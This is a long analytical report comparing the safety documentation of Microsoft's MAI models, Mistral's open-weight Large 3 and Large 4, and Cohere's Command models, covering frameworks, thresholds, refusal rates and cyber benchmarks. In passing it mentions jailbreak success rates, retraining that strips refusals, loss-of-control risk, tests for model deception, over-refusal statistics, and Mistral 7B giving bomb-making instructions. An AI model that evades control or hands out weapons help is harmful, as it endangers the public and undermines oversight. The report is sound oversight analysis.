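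Microsoft also trained the model to "forget" content that could help with weapons, violence or harm to children. This suggests Microsoft thought the model might have inherited such knowledge from its predecessors. Microsoft does not report how much the model knew before or after this training, though a test of hazardous knowledge would have measured both.

Microsoft's company-wide rules may explain why the cyber model received more attention. The company rewrote its Responsible AI Standard in 2026, and *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft applies some of its strictest measures to the systems with the greatest cyber ability. The same post describes work on the science of evaluation with government AI institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore. Microsoft therefore had contact with well-qualified outside testers, but its MAI documents don't name any of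 them as a tester.

### How Microsoft's framework works

Microsoft wrote its safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Seoul commitments and revised it a year later. The February 2026 version, which has two stages, was in force when MAI-Thinking-1 came out.

In the first stage, Microsoft looks for early signs of danger, which it calls leading indicators, by running benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, long tasks and software engineering. It chooses tests on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a high score on an easier test, such as MAI-Thinking-1's 97% on the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition AIME, would reveal little. Microsoft repeats this stage during and after training, before release, and at least every six months.

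A model that shows frontier abilities moves to the second stage, a deeper assessment of whether it could actually cause severe harm. Testers have to make a real effort to draw out the model's full ability, for example by retraining it or connecting it to tools. They also consider how much help it adds beyond existing tools, including other open-weight models. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical in each area:

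| Area | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Some help for a PhD-level expert developing a known threat | Meaningful help for such an expert with a new threat, or for someone with a science or engineering education with a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |
| Cyberattacks | Partly automates simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled person | Meaningful help for people of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks | Meaningful help for a low-skilled person with major vulnerabilities, or new strategies that let well-resourced experts attack hardened targets |
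| Autonomy | Completes software tasks of a few hours, with human help when things go badly wrong | Completes varied tasks worth several days of work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost |

Microsoft can release models rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. If a model is rated high or critical, Microsoft has to add safeguards until the rating falls to medium or below, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot. Senior executives make the final decision.

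These thresholds are more useful to outsiders than Amazon's single critical level, because a reader could see a model move from low to medium before it became dangerous. Microsoft's threshold for CBRN weapons is also easier to reach than Amazon's, which requires that a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon. But readers benefit from the extra levels only if Microsoft publishes the ratings.

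The February 2026 version also tracks loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation. Microsoft set no thresholds for either risk and wrote that it was still researching how to test for them. Google had published long chapters on both by that autumn.

### Does the framework allow the omission?

The answer depends mainly on whether the framework applied to MAI-Thinking-1 at all.

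The two versions define their scope differently. In 2025, Microsoft promised to check any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model whose main training took more than 10^26 operations. It defined frontier capabilities as performance beyond the best existing models. MAI-Thinking-1, which lost to Opus 4.6 in human ratings, would probably not have qualified for a check.

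In 2026, Microsoft replaced these tests with a legal one. It now checks models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with models it substantially retrains. This could bring more models into scope, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. The change also removed Microsoft's promise to check a model because its own staff expected it to be unusually capable. MAI-Thinking-1 is close to the AI Act's threshold, since its published size and token count imply slightly less than 10^25 operations before reinforcement learning.

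If the model was out of scope, the framework required no check, and Microsoft could skip dangerous-capability tests without breaking any promise. If it was in scope but the benchmarks gave no warning sign, Microsoft could also stop after the first stage. The published scores somewhat support this second possibility. Solving about half the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro does not show that a model can handle "the vast majority of coding tasks", though equalling Opus 4.6 would be a reason to look more closely.

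If the model did show frontier abilities, the framework required the deeper assessment, and "out of scope for this release" would be hard to defend. Microsoft may also have done the assessment and withheld the results. The framework lets the company protect commercially sensitive or dangerous information, but an overall rating such as "medium" would reveal little of either.

Both versions promise that a model's "risk classification", along with information about its capabilities, limitations and relevant evaluations, "will be shared publicly". Read strictly, this requires a public rating for every model under the framework. On a looser reading, only a model that has been through the deeper assessment has a rating to publish. Neither the model card nor the safety chapters of the technical report mention the framework, so readers cannot tell whether MAI-Thinking-1 was out of scope, passed the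 first stage or received a rating that Microsoft kept private.

The omission is therefore probably consistent with the letter of the framework, but only because Microsoft can decide whether a model is in scope without announcing its decision. One sentence in the model card, saying that the model was out of scope or that the first-stage benchmarks gave no cause for concern, would have let readers check that decision. The framework's nine out of nine in METR's comparison applies only to the policy, and MAI-Thinking-1 shows that the documents for a particular model may reflect little of even a complete policy.

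The same problem is more pronounced with the cyber model. Microsoft published no rating for it, even though it used the framework's language to describe its tests as "leading indicators of cyber capability" and examined malware, exploits and critical infrastructure, which all appear in the framework's thresholds or are close to them.

### The November models

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced seven more models in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026). One of them, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, makes the missing ratings harder to excuse. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026) reports that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym. RBC-Ukraine's *Microsoft кидає виклик GPT і Claude* makes the slightly weaker claim that it matched Astra on a related test, CyberGymE2E, at less than 2% of the cost per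 task.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Matching Astra on one benchmark does not make Microsoft's model equally dangerous, because finding flaws in a known body of software is easier than breaking into a well-defended network. Microsoft's model is also narrow, so it may do badly outside the tasks it was trained for, and Microsoft offers it only in its own products. But companies usually justify lighter documentation by saying that their models are weaker than the leaders', and Microsoft cannot say that about a model it advertises as equal to the leaders' in the area where they found the most danger.

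RBC-Ukraine reports that Microsoft also began licensing model weights to businesses, which can retrain them on private data and run them in a closed part of Microsoft's cloud. For models that have already had a deeper assessment, the framework lists the ability to retrain them as an example of a change that should prompt a new one. Customers who retrain a model could unintentionally weaken its refusals, so results like the June jailbreak rates might not apply to their versions.

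### Microsoft on the ten-row checklist

The Phi marks are for Phi-4 and its December 2024 technical report. The MAI marks combine the documents for MAI-Thinking-1 and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

| Row | Item | Phi-4 | MAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture and size | Yes | Yes | Parameter counts for both; a detailed design history for MAI-Thinking-1 |
| 2 | Training data | Partly | Yes | Types of data for Phi-4; named public sources, filtering and languages for MAI-Thinking-1, though its end dates conflict |
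| 3 | Capability benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Scores beside those of other companies' models |
| 4 | Misuse and over-refusal rates | Partly | Yes | Harmful answers only for Phi-4; both halves for MAI-Thinking-1, by type of harm |
| 5 | Red-teaming | Partly | Yes | Mostly descriptions for Phi-4; attack success rates for MAI-Thinking-1, with three rivals |
| 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | No | Partly | Cyber scores for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash; "out of scope" for MAI-Thinking-1 |
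| 7 | Finding against thresholds | No | No | Phi-4 came out before the framework; no published rating for either MAI model |
| 8 | The model's own conduct | No | Partly | An honesty test for MAI-Thinking-1, but no section on deception or awareness of being tested |
| 9 | Named outside testers | No | No | Microsoft's own red team for Phi-4; unnamed outsiders for MAI |
| 10 | Safeguards and release decision | Partly | Partly | Safety training and, for MAI, access limits, but little on why Microsoft judged the models safe to release |

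MAI does better than Nova in four of the first five rows and equals it in the other. Nova is ahead on rows 6, 7 and 9, which cover severe risks and outside scrutiny. A long technical report could have covered those subjects too. For example, Phuong and colleagues' work on dangerous-capability tests is a research paper, and Microsoft cites it in the sentence that rules such tests out.

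## Mistral: do open weights make up for short documentation?

Microsoft wrote 109 pages about MAI-Thinking-1, which customers reached through its cloud. Mistral publishes much less about each of its main models but lets anyone download them. That is its best answer to complaints about thin documentation, because outsiders with the weights can run any safety test or retrain a model to stop refusing requests and see what it knows. Whether this makes up for the missing documentation depends on whether outsiders run those tests and how much they still couldn't learn from the weights.

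### The cards for Large 3 and Medium 3.5

Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025. Mistral's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives the size (675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them used for each token) and the hardware (3,000 Nvidia H200 chips). It also lists suitable uses and recommended settings, but most of it is sample code.

The card lists three limitations: dedicated reasoning models can beat Large 3 at strict reasoning, models built for images can beat it at vision, and its size makes it hard to run. It advises users to keep images roughly square, but it has nothing on red-teaming, dangerous capabilities or harmful requests, such as whether the model will explain how to make a bomb. The card meets most of the Seoul preamble's line on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Its only statement on unsuitable uses is that users must not infringe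 other people's rights.

Two outside organisations have described the same gaps. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* is a separate card that follows the chipmaker's own template. It lists "Undisclosed" in the fields for how the developer collected and labelled its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* (2026), an entry in an academic database of how open each model is, found no information on training data, no training code and no preprint. It says the card contains "primarily inference information", meaning instructions for running the model. The index links to another company's card by mistake, but the description fits Mistral's.

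Mistral's (2025) documentation page for Large 3 has two sentences about the model. On the page, Mistral now tells customers to use Large 4 instead and gives 31 October 2026 as the date it deprecated Large 3.

Mistral released Medium 3.5 on 29 April 2026 and introduced it in a post about Vibe, its coding tool, titled "Remote agents in Vibe", rather than in a separate launch post. The Decoder reported that the model scored 77.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, and that Mistral's own charts showed it far behind Claude on banking tasks. Mistral's Hugging Face card explains how to connect the model to Vibe or run it on a local server. By mid-November, Mistral's *Models Overview* had moved Medium 3.5 to its list of deprecated and retired models.

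Mistral also has a legal site with a page for each model family. The Large 3 page classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model" under European rules and offers a zip file of documentation. Neither the card nor the documentation page for Large 3 mentions this file. In May 2026, the Medium family's page listed version 3.5 with the same classification but offered no file to download.

Mistral can document a model in detail when it chooses. Its June 2025 paper on Magistral, its first reasoning model, explains how the company changed a standard reinforcement-learning method, how it selected mathematics and coding problems, and how it rewarded the model for reasoning in the user's language. It also describes experiments that failed. The paper would do well on the first rows of the ten-row checklist, but it reports no tests of dangerous capabilities, so it is no substitute for a system card.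 Mistral does not seem to have published a comparable paper for Large 3, Medium 3.5 or Large 4.

### What came with Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, using text in more than 160 languages. In the announcement, the company also promised more details of the architecture, more benchmarks and an account of its "post-training methodology".

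Mistral Large 4 was not yet open when Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims, wrote about it in 2026. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* pointed out that Mistral's announcement used the term "open-weight" six times, while its documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

Mistral released the weights on 29 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral also released a compressed version that runs on four of Nvidia's high-end B200 or B300 chips. Mistral's post that day included the additional benchmarks it had promised, most of them on coding. The post also reported three more weeks of reinforcement learning guided by customers' feedback, but it gave much less detail about training than the Magistral paper. If Mistral has written a fuller account of Large 4's training, it did not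 feature it prominently in the release.

Sources differ slightly even on basic facts. Mistral's preview post gave 49 billion active parameters, while Stanciuc and Le Recul both gave 52 billion. Anyone with the weights can find the correct figure by counting the parameters.

The October posts do contain safety information, which the Large 3 card did not. All of it concerns cybersecurity.

### No safety framework

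METR's index lists Mistral among the companies that had not produced the safety framework they promised at Seoul. From September 2023 to 24 August 2026, Mistral published no blog post whose title announces such a framework. It could have published one elsewhere on its site, though METR would probably have found it.

Mistral does not seem to have explained the omission. The closest thing to a reason is Arthur Mensch's view that safety depends on how people use a model. But this would not excuse the company from the Seoul text, under which signatories are meant to assess the model as well as the system built on it. A company that thinks models carry little severe risk could also say so in a short framework, as Cohere more or less did.

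A framework would have been particularly useful for Large 4, because readers would have known in advance how much help with cyberattacks Mistral considered too much for a model that anyone can download. Without one, nobody outside the company knows whether Mistral had such a limit.

### Cyber results as a selling point

Mistral does not appear to have published any results on CBRN weapons or automated AI research for these models. It has published several cybersecurity results, which it presents as evidence that the model is good.

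In the preview post, Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 37 of the 40 Cybench challenges (93%) and called the score "one of the highest" reported for an open-weight model. Nova 2 Lite had solved at most six, which Amazon counted as evidence that the model was safe to release.

The two results may not be strictly comparable, because testers can give a model more attempts or better tools. Large 4 may also have seen solutions to these public challenges in training, and outsiders can't rule this out because Mistral doesn't disclose its training data. Still, a jump from six challenges to 37 is too large to dismiss. Any company with a cyber threshold would have had to examine such a model closely before release.

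There are independent figures too. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested the preview on its Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix flaws in real software. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the scores, all percentages except the index itself:

| Model | Weights | Cyber Index | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E |
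|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Open | 56 | 63 | 26 | 79 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | Open | 50 | 56 | 20 | 74 |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | Open from 29 October | 50 | 51 | 16 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 33 | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 29 | 58 | 27 | 1 |

Each index score matches the average of the three tests. Astra and Opus 5.5 have low totals because they scored almost nothing on CyberGym-E2E, which asks a model to find a flaw, reproduce it and then patch it. They refuse the task, as Mistral itself points out. On the other two tests, Astra averages 50% and Opus 5.5 about 43%, against about 34% for Large 4. Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore probably more capable, and Large 4 does better on the index because it is more willing to attempt the task.

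Mistral presents this willingness as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. The argument is sound, but reproducing a flaw helps attackers for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a score near zero, and annoyed some legitimate customers, to avoid giving that help to everyone.

Stanciuc reports that the score on this test fell from 82% for the preview to 79% for the full release on Hugging Face, although the overall index rose from 50 to 51. The drop may be noise, or the extra training may have made the model a little more cautious.

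### How often Large 4 refuses

The only safety rate Mistral has published for Large 4 is its refusal rate on malicious cyber requests. According to the October post about the weights, the model refused 96.6% of them on average, which Mistral calls the highest rate it measured among open models. The preview had refused 95%. Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Google's Gemma 4 84% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%.

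The prompts came from the cyber-related parts of three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. Using public sets is good practice because others can repeat the test. But the note under the chart does not give the number of prompts, so a gap of two or three points between Large 4 and Kimi K3 could reflect a difference of only a few answers.

Mistral also compares Large 4 with different models on cyber ability and on refusals. In the same post, it compares Large 4's cyber ability with that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which both score higher on the Cyber Index, at 57% and 56%. Neither model appears in the refusal chart, which includes DeepSeek's V4 Pro instead. Readers therefore cannot tell how Large 4's refusals compare with those of its two strongest open rivals in cyber ability.

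The post also claims that Large 4 handles defensive work "without unnecessary refusals" but gives no refusal rate. The CyberGym-E2E score is indirect evidence for the claim, since a model that refused to reproduce flaws could not have reached 79%.

As with Microsoft's Phi models, a refusal rate applies only to the version the company released. Readers can learn a good deal from Mistral's figures about how Large 4 responds to a casual user, but very little about what a determined user could get from it.

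### The case for open weights

Mistral's first argument is that open weights help defenders. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, told Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that customers had complained of having limited or no access to closed models for defence. A company with its own copy of a model's weights cannot lose access in the middle of an attack because a supplier has changed its rules. This benefit has grown as the leading laboratories have restricted their models' cyber abilities.

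Of the arguments for open weights, outside scrutiny is the most relevant to documentation. Researchers need a company's permission to test a closed model without its safeguards. Anyone with the hardware can run such tests, which METR and FAR.AI have recommended, on Mistral's open-weight models without asking the company.

Mensch's argument about use also has some practical support, because Mistral supplies tools for controlling its models. It has offered a moderation service since November 2024, and in August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe. A bank's deployment of Large 4 can be safer than the bare model if the bank puts it behind such a filter, monitors its staff and blocks what it does not want.

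But the argument holds only if the deployer and the possible wrongdoer are different people. A criminal who downloads Large 4 is also its deployer and will not install Shieldstral.

The strongest defence of releasing Large 4 is that attackers could already download similar help, though Mistral does not stress this in its posts. When Large 4 came out, MiMo-V2.6-Pro had open weights and a higher score on the Cyber Index. Based on the published scores, Mistral's release probably added little to the danger from cyberattacks. This argument does not apply to biological or chemical weapons, because nobody seems to have published a comparison for them.

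### What outside tests have found

The record of outside testing is thinner than the argument for open weights would lead one to expect.

MLCommons, an industry consortium for AI benchmarks, runs a safety test called AILuminate. The test sends a chatbot prompts in twelve categories of harm, including weapons, child sexual exploitation and self-harm, and counts the answers that break its standard. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the results of the French version for Mistral's flagship model of November 2024. The overall grade was "Very Good", the second highest of five.

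The grade is for the model together with a filter that checked its answers, so it is weak evidence of how the weights perform alone. It does support Mensch's view that a deployer who adds protection can get a good result.

MLCommons grades most systems against a reference built from two small open-weight models, the safest it tested among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system earns "Very Good", the second-highest grade, if it gives fewer than half as many bad answers as the reference. In the weapons category, the boundaries between grades imply that the reference gave bad answers to about 30% of prompts, so a system could do so on nearly 15% and still earn "Very Good" there. The published overall grade covers all twelve categories together.

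MLCommons warns that a good grade shows only that it found no critical weakness. The prompts imitate a "naive or moderately knowledgeable user", so the test does not measure how much the model would help someone with training. Mistral has since retired or deprecated this version of Large, and the grade does not apply to Large 3 or Large 4.

Outsiders have caught at least one serious problem. In 2023, critics got bomb-making instructions from Mistral 7B, exposing a problem that the company's documents had left out. This is the kind of outside checking that defenders of open weights describe, but it happened after release, and Mensch stood by the model.

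Most other outside results measure ability. Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 on software flaws, and Amazon tested it on software engineering and scientific tasks to make Ergo look good by comparison. Such tests are easy to justify because customers want the results. A careful study of whether a model helps people make a pathogen needs experts, volunteers and secrecy, and customers aren't asking for one. By December 2026, no outside group seemed to have published such a study for Large 4.

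Size makes the problem worse, because fewer people can test a model with a trillion parameters than one with seven billion. A student can test Mistral 7B on a good home computer. The compressed version of Large 4 needs four data-centre chips, and Journal du Net reported that fuller versions need up to eight. Large 3 gives a rough idea of the likely interest. At one point, Hugging Face counted 635 downloads in a month for one version of the model and listed no hosting company offering it on the site. Other versions and services would add to that total.

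### Copies that nobody can recall

Open weights also limit how Mistral can respond when a test finds something bad. Amazon could respond to its radiological finding by strengthening Nova 2 Lite's filters. Mistral can do the same on its own servers, where, according to Journal du Net, it monitors access to Large 4 and automatically blocks malicious requests, but it cannot do so for copies on other people's machines.

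Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, argued in favour of open weights by telling Journal du Net that nobody could ever cut off access to the model, because that is much harder once the weights are all over the internet. This reassures a hospital that fears losing its tools to a foreign government's export ban, but it should worry anyone who thinks Large 4 might turn out to have a dangerous ability. Even Mistral's decision to deprecate Large 3 in October affects only those who use it through Mistral.

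The testing that matters most therefore comes before release, and Mistral did some. For about three weeks, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, "vetted partners" and state authorities a version of Large 4 with less moderation and more cyber ability. This was sensible because testers who face fewer refusals can see more of what the model can do, and a staged release leaves time to act on what they find.

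The company has not published what they found. The one partner quoted at length in the weights post, the consultancy Booz Allen, praised the model's cost and its ability to detect vulnerabilities. This is a customer's reference, and it does not show whether anyone tried to use Large 4 to attack a network, or how far they got.

The timing also raises doubts about how much the testing could have changed. At the start of the preview, Mistral told Journal du Net that it planned to publish the weights on 27 October, and it published them two days after that date. It kept training the model during the preview, so the version the public received was stronger at coding than the one partners had at first. Mistral may have given partners updated versions and may have been ready to delay the release, but it has not described any finding that would have made it do so.

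Weights also do not reveal what data a model was trained on. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which gave Mistral's Medium 3 no points for data disclosure, quotes a company help page that says, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." In the October post, Mistral nevertheless advertised Large 4's "clear lineage from inception to release", which seems to mean that Mistral trained the model itself, in Europe, from the beginning. An outsider who wants to know whether Mistral removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the data, or whether the data included the Cybench solutions, can only probe the finished model and guess.

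### Mistral on the ten-row checklist

The marks for Large 3 are based on its Hugging Face card, and those for Large 4 on the two October posts. They exclude the archive on Mistral's legal site, which may contain more information about data and training.

| Row | Item | Large 3 | Large 4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Architecture and size | Yes | Yes | Total and active parameters, number and type of training chips |
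| 2 | Training data | No | Partly | Nothing on the Large 3 card; only the number of languages for Large 4 |
| 3 | Capability benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Charts for both, with other open models for comparison |
| 4 | Misuse and over-refusal rates | No | Partly | A refusal rate for malicious cyber requests; no rate for harmless ones |
| 5 | Red-teaming | No | Partly | Kinds of tester and reduced moderation, but no findings |
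| 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations | No | Partly | Cyber scores, published as a selling point; nothing on CBRN weapons or AI research |
| 7 | Finding against thresholds | No | No | No published framework, so no thresholds |
| 8 | The model's own conduct | No | No | No tests for deception, rule-breaking or awareness of being tested |
| 9 | Named outside testers | No | Partly | Booz Allen and Artificial Analysis, on cyber ability only |
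| 10 | Safeguards and release decision | No | Partly | A staged release and built-in refusals, but no reasons for judging the weights safe to publish |

Because the weights are open, outsiders with enough money and hardware could improve some of these marks. They could measure refusals, attack the safeguards, test for dangerous knowledge and watch how the model behaves as an agent, which would cover rows 4, 5, 6 and 8. Testing would not recover the training data (row 2) or Mistral's reasons for releasing the model (row 10). Row 7 is the easiest for Mistral to fill, but it needs a framework first.

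## Cohere: are business risks a fair substitute for catastrophic ones?

Mistral promised a safety framework at Seoul and does not appear to have published one. Cohere published its framework on time, in February 2025, but built it around the risks its business customers face. It set aside the weapons and autonomy risks that take up much of the leading developers' system cards. That choice is reasonable for a model that a bank runs on its own servers, but harder to defend for Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026 under a licence that lets anyone download, change and use it.

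### How the framework ranks risks

Cohere's starting point is that "we prioritize mitigating risks most salient to enterprises". It argues that companies consider a model safe to use when it doesn't produce harmful outputs and when outsiders cannot breach the systems and data around it. In the announcement, Cohere wrote more bluntly, "We are not focused on speculative risks".

Cohere sorts the risks that come from the model itself into malicious use, such as help with cybercrime, and harm in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that damages a person or group. It treats attacks on its own systems separately, including theft of a model and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be where customers use the model. The framework has four worked examples, which Cohere calls illustrative:

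| Possible harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising résumés for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

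Cohere rates the likelihood of the two most severe harms in the table as "low", and its only stated reason is that employers usually control how staff use internal tools. That reason doesn't apply where employers lack this control. Cohere also doesn't say which combination of likelihood and severity would stop a release.

None of the examples involves CBRN weapons. Cohere discusses radiological and nuclear weapons, biological risk, autonomy and self-replication only as risks covered by other companies' frameworks. It does not commit to testing its own models for them or say what evidence would lead it to start.

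### A release rule without a capability threshold

Cohere has a release rule that it calls its "bright line". A model is acceptable when tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". The chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist.

This is a sensible rule for product quality, since customers who upgrade want the new version to be at least as good as the old one. It works less well as a limit on danger, because it compares a model with its predecessor rather than with a fixed level of risk. If the predecessor was unsafe, an equally unsafe successor would pass, and declines too small to count as significant could add up over several releases.

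Under Cohere's rule, a gain in ability also counts as an improvement. Command A, released in March 2025, scored about 51% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, according to its Hugging Face page. Command A Reasoning, released five months later, scored about 67%, according to Cohere Labs, the company's research arm. Under Microsoft's framework, by contrast, a rise in scientific reasoning is one of the early signs that can lead to a deeper assessment.

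Under the Seoul text, Cohere could have based a threshold on the setting in which people use its models, which would have suited its argument well. But "no worse than last time" does not define when a severe risk would become intolerable.

Cohere promised to update the framework as it developed new practices. In early December 2026, its announcement still described the February 2025 text as the first published version, and no revision seems to have followed. In the meantime, Cohere released its first reasoning model, doubled the number of languages its main model supports, and adopted a much more permissive licence.

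### Command A: the best-documented model

Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) covers a 111-billion-parameter model for business use and a smaller model, Command R7B. Its safety chapters are more detailed than anything Mistral published for Large 3 or Large 4.

Cohere trained the model to avoid promoting harm in five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. The model may still give facts and educational material on these subjects.

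Customers can adjust this behaviour with two safety modes. The contextual mode is close to the default but allows sexual content. The strict mode avoids all five subjects and profanity. Cohere contrasts a journalist, who may need to write about violence, with a large company that wants narrow limits for its whole workforce.

The modes work through written instructions placed at the start of a conversation. In the strict mode, Cohere instructs the model to refuse help with illegal activities, refer medical and legal questions to a professional, and not generate lottery numbers. The instruction on illegal activities is probably the closest the modes come to covering weapons, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer writes these instructions and can leave that one out.

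#### Balancing refusals against usefulness

A model trained on too many refusals learns to refuse harmless requests as well. Cohere regards this as a possible harm in itself, for example if a model refused to summarise résumés more often when they were not in English.

Cohere split its safety training data into examples the model should refuse and examples it should answer. The second group included factual questions on sensitive subjects and harmless requests that used the same vocabulary as harmful ones. The split let the engineers change the balance between the two groups during training.

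Cohere found that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, worked better for making the model safe. Preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, did more to limit needless refusals. Cohere combined the two with equal weight to produce a "safety expert", one of six specialised versions of the model, and then averaged the parameters of all six into a single model. The largest improvement in safe and helpful answers came from a final round of training on human preferences.

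Before any of this, Cohere filtered the training data to remove websites known for child abuse material or sexual content. The report does not mention removing material on weapons.

#### The results

Cohere gave each model prompts intended to draw out harmful answers, used another AI model to judge the answers, and checked the judge's reliability against human reviewers. It tested the models without any safety instructions, to imitate use outside its own service. The table shows the percentage of safe answers (higher is better), followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused (lower is better).

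| Measure | Command A | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 89.7 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 71.0 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 87.5 | 98.5 | 33.7 | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| Misinformation | 67.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Sexual content | 63.1 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 91.6 | 8.0 |
| Self-harm | 61.2 | 90.4 | 69.9 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
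| Overall safety, as published | 70.4 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 45.7 |
| Needless refusals, public XSTest set | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Needless refusals, Cohere's own set | 7.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Command A came third among the large models. Cohere describes it as "closely following" Claude and Qwen, which is true of Qwen but generous in Claude's case. Cohere says the overall score is an equally weighted average of the five categories. The small models' published scores fit that description, but the large models' scores are all lower than their category averages. Averaging the categories gives Command A 73.9% and Claude 90.7%, which leaves the top three in the same order but widens the gap between Command A and Claude from about 10 points to 17. The published scores may include something that the category table leaves out.

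Some of the tests were probably small. Nearly all the misinformation scores are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 prompts, so a few different answers could change the ranking in that category.

Cohere also compared answers head to head, and Command A beat every large rival. Claude won only 26% of its comparisons, which Cohere says was often because its refusals were unspecific. When both answers were safe, the panel of AI judges chose the better-written or more useful one. The results are useful to a customer, but they mostly measure helpfulness. The panel agreed with human reviewers only 78% of the time.

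Command A's refusal results depend on the test. It refused fewer harmless requests than Claude or GPT-4o on XSTest, which Cohere acknowledges is now too easy to distinguish good models. On Cohere's own prompts, Command A refused more often than Claude and tied for the highest rate among the large models. Cohere collected those prompts by looking for mistakes in its previous model, so they may be unusually hard for Command A too.

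These figures are also a rare example of the bright line in use. Command A raised the share of safe answers to 70.4%, from 30.2% for its predecessor, Command R+ Refresh, but needless refusals on Cohere's prompts also rose, from 5.3% to 7.1%. The refusal percentages are consistent with a set of 170 prompts, in which case the increase would be three answers. Cohere could fairly call that insignificant, but it doesn't say how large a decline would be significant.

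#### The tests closest to customers' work

The most original test follows from the framework's first example. Cohere asked models to summarise how well candidates suited a job, changed the race or gender on the résumé, and checked whether the summaries differed in readability, subjectivity or attitude towards the candidate. Command A showed no gender effect and failed about 1% of the checks for race. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 did about as well, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no failures. Cohere says most bias in automated hiring occurs earlier, when software picks which résumés to show.

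The ten-row checklist has no row for discrimination, so Cohere gets no credit for this work. A company choosing hiring software would probably find the work more useful than a virology score.

Cohere's safety chapters have gaps even by its own business standard. Two of the framework's four examples are insecure code and malware, but the chapters report no tests of either, although Cohere advertises Command A for programming. The framework also lists prompt injection and "excessive agency", meaning a model takes more action than it should. Cohere calls Command A "agent-optimised", but the safety chapters have no results on how it behaves as an agent.

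### Shorter documents for stronger models

Command A Reasoning followed in August 2025. Cohere's launch post, *Command A Reasoning* (2025), covers safety in two short paragraphs and a chart. The five areas are the same as before, except that conspiracy theories replace misinformation. Based on its own tests, Cohere claims the model strikes the "strongest balance among competitors between safety and usefulness". The Decoder's *Cohere unveils Command A Reasoning, a model for enterprise research and workflows* repeated the claim and attributed it to the company.

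The model does not seem to have a full report. Its model card refers readers to the launch post, while the card for Command A, also from Cohere Labs, links to its technical report. The European Open Source AI Index found no preprint for the model. Cohere's documentation page describes the model's uses and hardware in a few lines.

Cohere has published even less on the safety of Command A+. The launch post, *Introducing Command A+* (2026), reports large gains in ability, from 37% to 85% on a test of customer-service agents and from 3% to 25% on a hard test of command-line work, but has no safety section. The Cohere Labs model card gives the model's size (218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active), its design and pages of sample code, but no safety results, and it too refers readers to the launch post. There seems to be no technical report for this model.

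The model's documentation page is better organised than its predecessor's. Cohere lists the release date, licence, hardware and types of training data in an order that closely follows a European Union form, and links to a public summary of the training content. Cohere says it filtered the data for "toxic or harmful content" but gives no safety results.

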